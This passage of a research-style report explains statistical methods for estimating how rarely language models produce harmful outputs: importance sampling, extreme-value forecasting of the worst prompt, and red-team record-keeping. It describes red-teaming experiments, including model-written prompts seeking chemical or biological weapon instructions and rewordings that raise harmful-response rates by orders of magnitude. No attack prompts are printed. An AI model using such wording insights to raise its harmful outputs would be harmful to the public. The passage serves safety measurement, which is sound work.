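Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this to estimate the prompt-level probability of harm. They sample responses from a less safe version of the model and reweight them by how likely each one is from the real model. Suppose the less safe version gives a harmful response half the time, and each of those responses is 5,000 times as likely from it as from the real model. In 500 samples, about 250 would be harmful, and the estimate would be

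$$\frac{250}{500} \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Sampling 500 responses from the real model would usually find no harmful outputs. In practice the ratio differs from one response to the next, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues report that they could still estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and that their estimates generally matched those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples.

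They also showed how much a single response can miss by giving five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, first sampling one response per request and then 10,000.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

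The fifth model, Llama-3.2-1B, rose from 16.6% to 99.5%. Some of these increases could come from errors by the automated grader. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if the model never produced a harmful one. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the grader's errors were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but even a few errors could still raise these percentages noticeably.

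The check on the importance sampling estimates also excluded requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary samples. It therefore supports estimates down to about 1 in 10,000, but not much smaller ones, such as the method's estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a related method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. Each estimate used only 128 samples from a version of the model prepared beforehand. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose events that were easy to verify, and harmful content is harder to define.

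The definition of harm matters because a sampling method aimed at one kind of harm can miss another. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They pause partly written responses, continue more copies of those that seem likely to become harmful, and adjust the responses' statistical weights so that the total probability stays the same. A developer that later changes its definition of harm can regrade the same responses and still get an unbiased estimate.

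All three methods estimate $\phi(x)$ for a prompt already chosen. A developer could apply them to a random sample of ordinary prompts and average the results, which would estimate prevalence even if none of the real responses was harmful. How much this helps depends on how the harm is spread across prompts. A handful of prompts would be enough if every prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, but the developer would still have to sample millions if one prompt in a million always produced harm and the rest never did.

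### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast what will happen with many more prompts than they can test. They estimate the prompt-level probability for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the highest values. They first convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log \phi)$$

Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

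$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate $Q(n)$ for a larger $n$, and convert it back to a probability with $\phi = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% probability of producing a harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% probability. Extending a straight line through these two points on the score's scale gives a probability of at least 4.6% for one prompt in 10,000 and at least 12.9% for one in 100,000. The developer could therefore expect about one in 100,000 such prompts to work at least 12.9% of the time, even though no test prompt worked more than occasionally.

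In the main test, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, designed to obtain instructions for making it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest prompt-level probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was larger, about 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), because some forecasts were much further off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases.

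These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer, because this takes less computing time. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked them for a key word, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The most important assumption is that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The researchers didn't study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The results are therefore good evidence about scaling up from a thousand prompts to tens of thousands of the same kind, but not about using a red team's prompts to predict how a model will respond to a billion ordinary ones.

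Prevalence depends on the average probability of a harmful output across the prompts people send, so the probability for the worst prompt doesn't measure it. A prompt that produces a harmful output half the time adds almost nothing to prevalence if only one person sends it once.

### How much wording matters within a category

Angell and colleagues also asked an AI model to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes.

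| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.000093% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000013% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

For Phi-4, the difference is a factor of about 200,000. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical difference, and the smallest estimates are too low to check by ordinary sampling. But when the researchers sampled directly from the models, the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful responses sooner. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

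All 26 versions of the request belong to the same category, use the same language and ask for nearly the same thing, so a detection model with those covariates would treat them as equally easy to trigger. By comparison, success rates for the four kinds of violation in the large competition to attack AI agents differed by a factor of only about 2.4. Category may still explain some of the variation, but it is a weak covariate if wording within a category can matter this much.

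A failure mode can include many wordings, so testers who try enough of them will even out some of the differences between wordings. Whether testers find the failure then depends heavily on how persistent they are. Suppose three testers look for the same failure mode, in which one of 25 wordings works 19% of the time and the others almost never do. A tester who tries one wording at random, once, has a 0.8% chance of triggering the failure. One who tries every wording once has a 19% chance, and one who tries every wording four times has a 57% chance.

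Prevalence depends on how often users choose the susceptible wording. If one in 25 requests used it, 0.76% of requests would produce harmful outputs, but if one in 2,500 did, 0.0076% would. A red team that tested all 25 wordings equally would estimate 0.76% in both cases.

### What a campaign could record

Neither $u(x)$ nor $s(x)$ is usually known for prompts written by human red-teamers. Testers who improvise can't state $s(x)$, and the exact text of an elaborate jailbreak has probably never appeared in the developer's logs. If that text is missing from a billion logged prompts, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 3 in a billion on its frequency, but users might type thousands of variants that work equally well.

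A developer therefore needs to know how often each kind of prompt occurs, rather than each exact text. Before the campaign, it could group the ordinary prompts in its logs by request, language and wording, and count each group. Testers would then record which group each of their prompts belongs to. This works only if testers' prompts produce harmful outputs about as often as users' prompts in the same group, and the rewording experiment gives good reason to doubt that they do.

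A safer design would draw real prompts at random from each group, record the probability of drawing each one, and give them to testers. The testers would run each prompt unchanged before adapting it. The developer could weight the results from the unchanged prompts to match ordinary use, and the adapted prompts would show what a determined attacker could do. Privacy is an obstacle, because rewording messages to protect users might also change how the model responds.

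Testers should also record how many responses they sampled for each prompt and how many were harmful. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluation judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that failed, but not the share of responses that did, which they would need to estimate prevalence.

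One response per prompt is too few even to show how a model usually behaves. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts. Measuring rare failures would take far more responses, or importance sampling.

Recording which prompts led to which would also help. Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last result, has run only one trial. The developer can sample the final prompt again to estimate its prompt-level probability, but this doesn't show how likely another team would be to find that prompt.

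A developer can't learn from these records how often users will type a prompt that no one has typed yet, but can estimate the number of harmful responses under different assumptions about use. If a prompt works 19% of the time, ten uses a day would produce about two harmful responses, and 1,000 uses would produce 190. Out of a billion responses a day, 190 would be 0.019 per 100,000, far too few to appear in a random sample of ordinary size.
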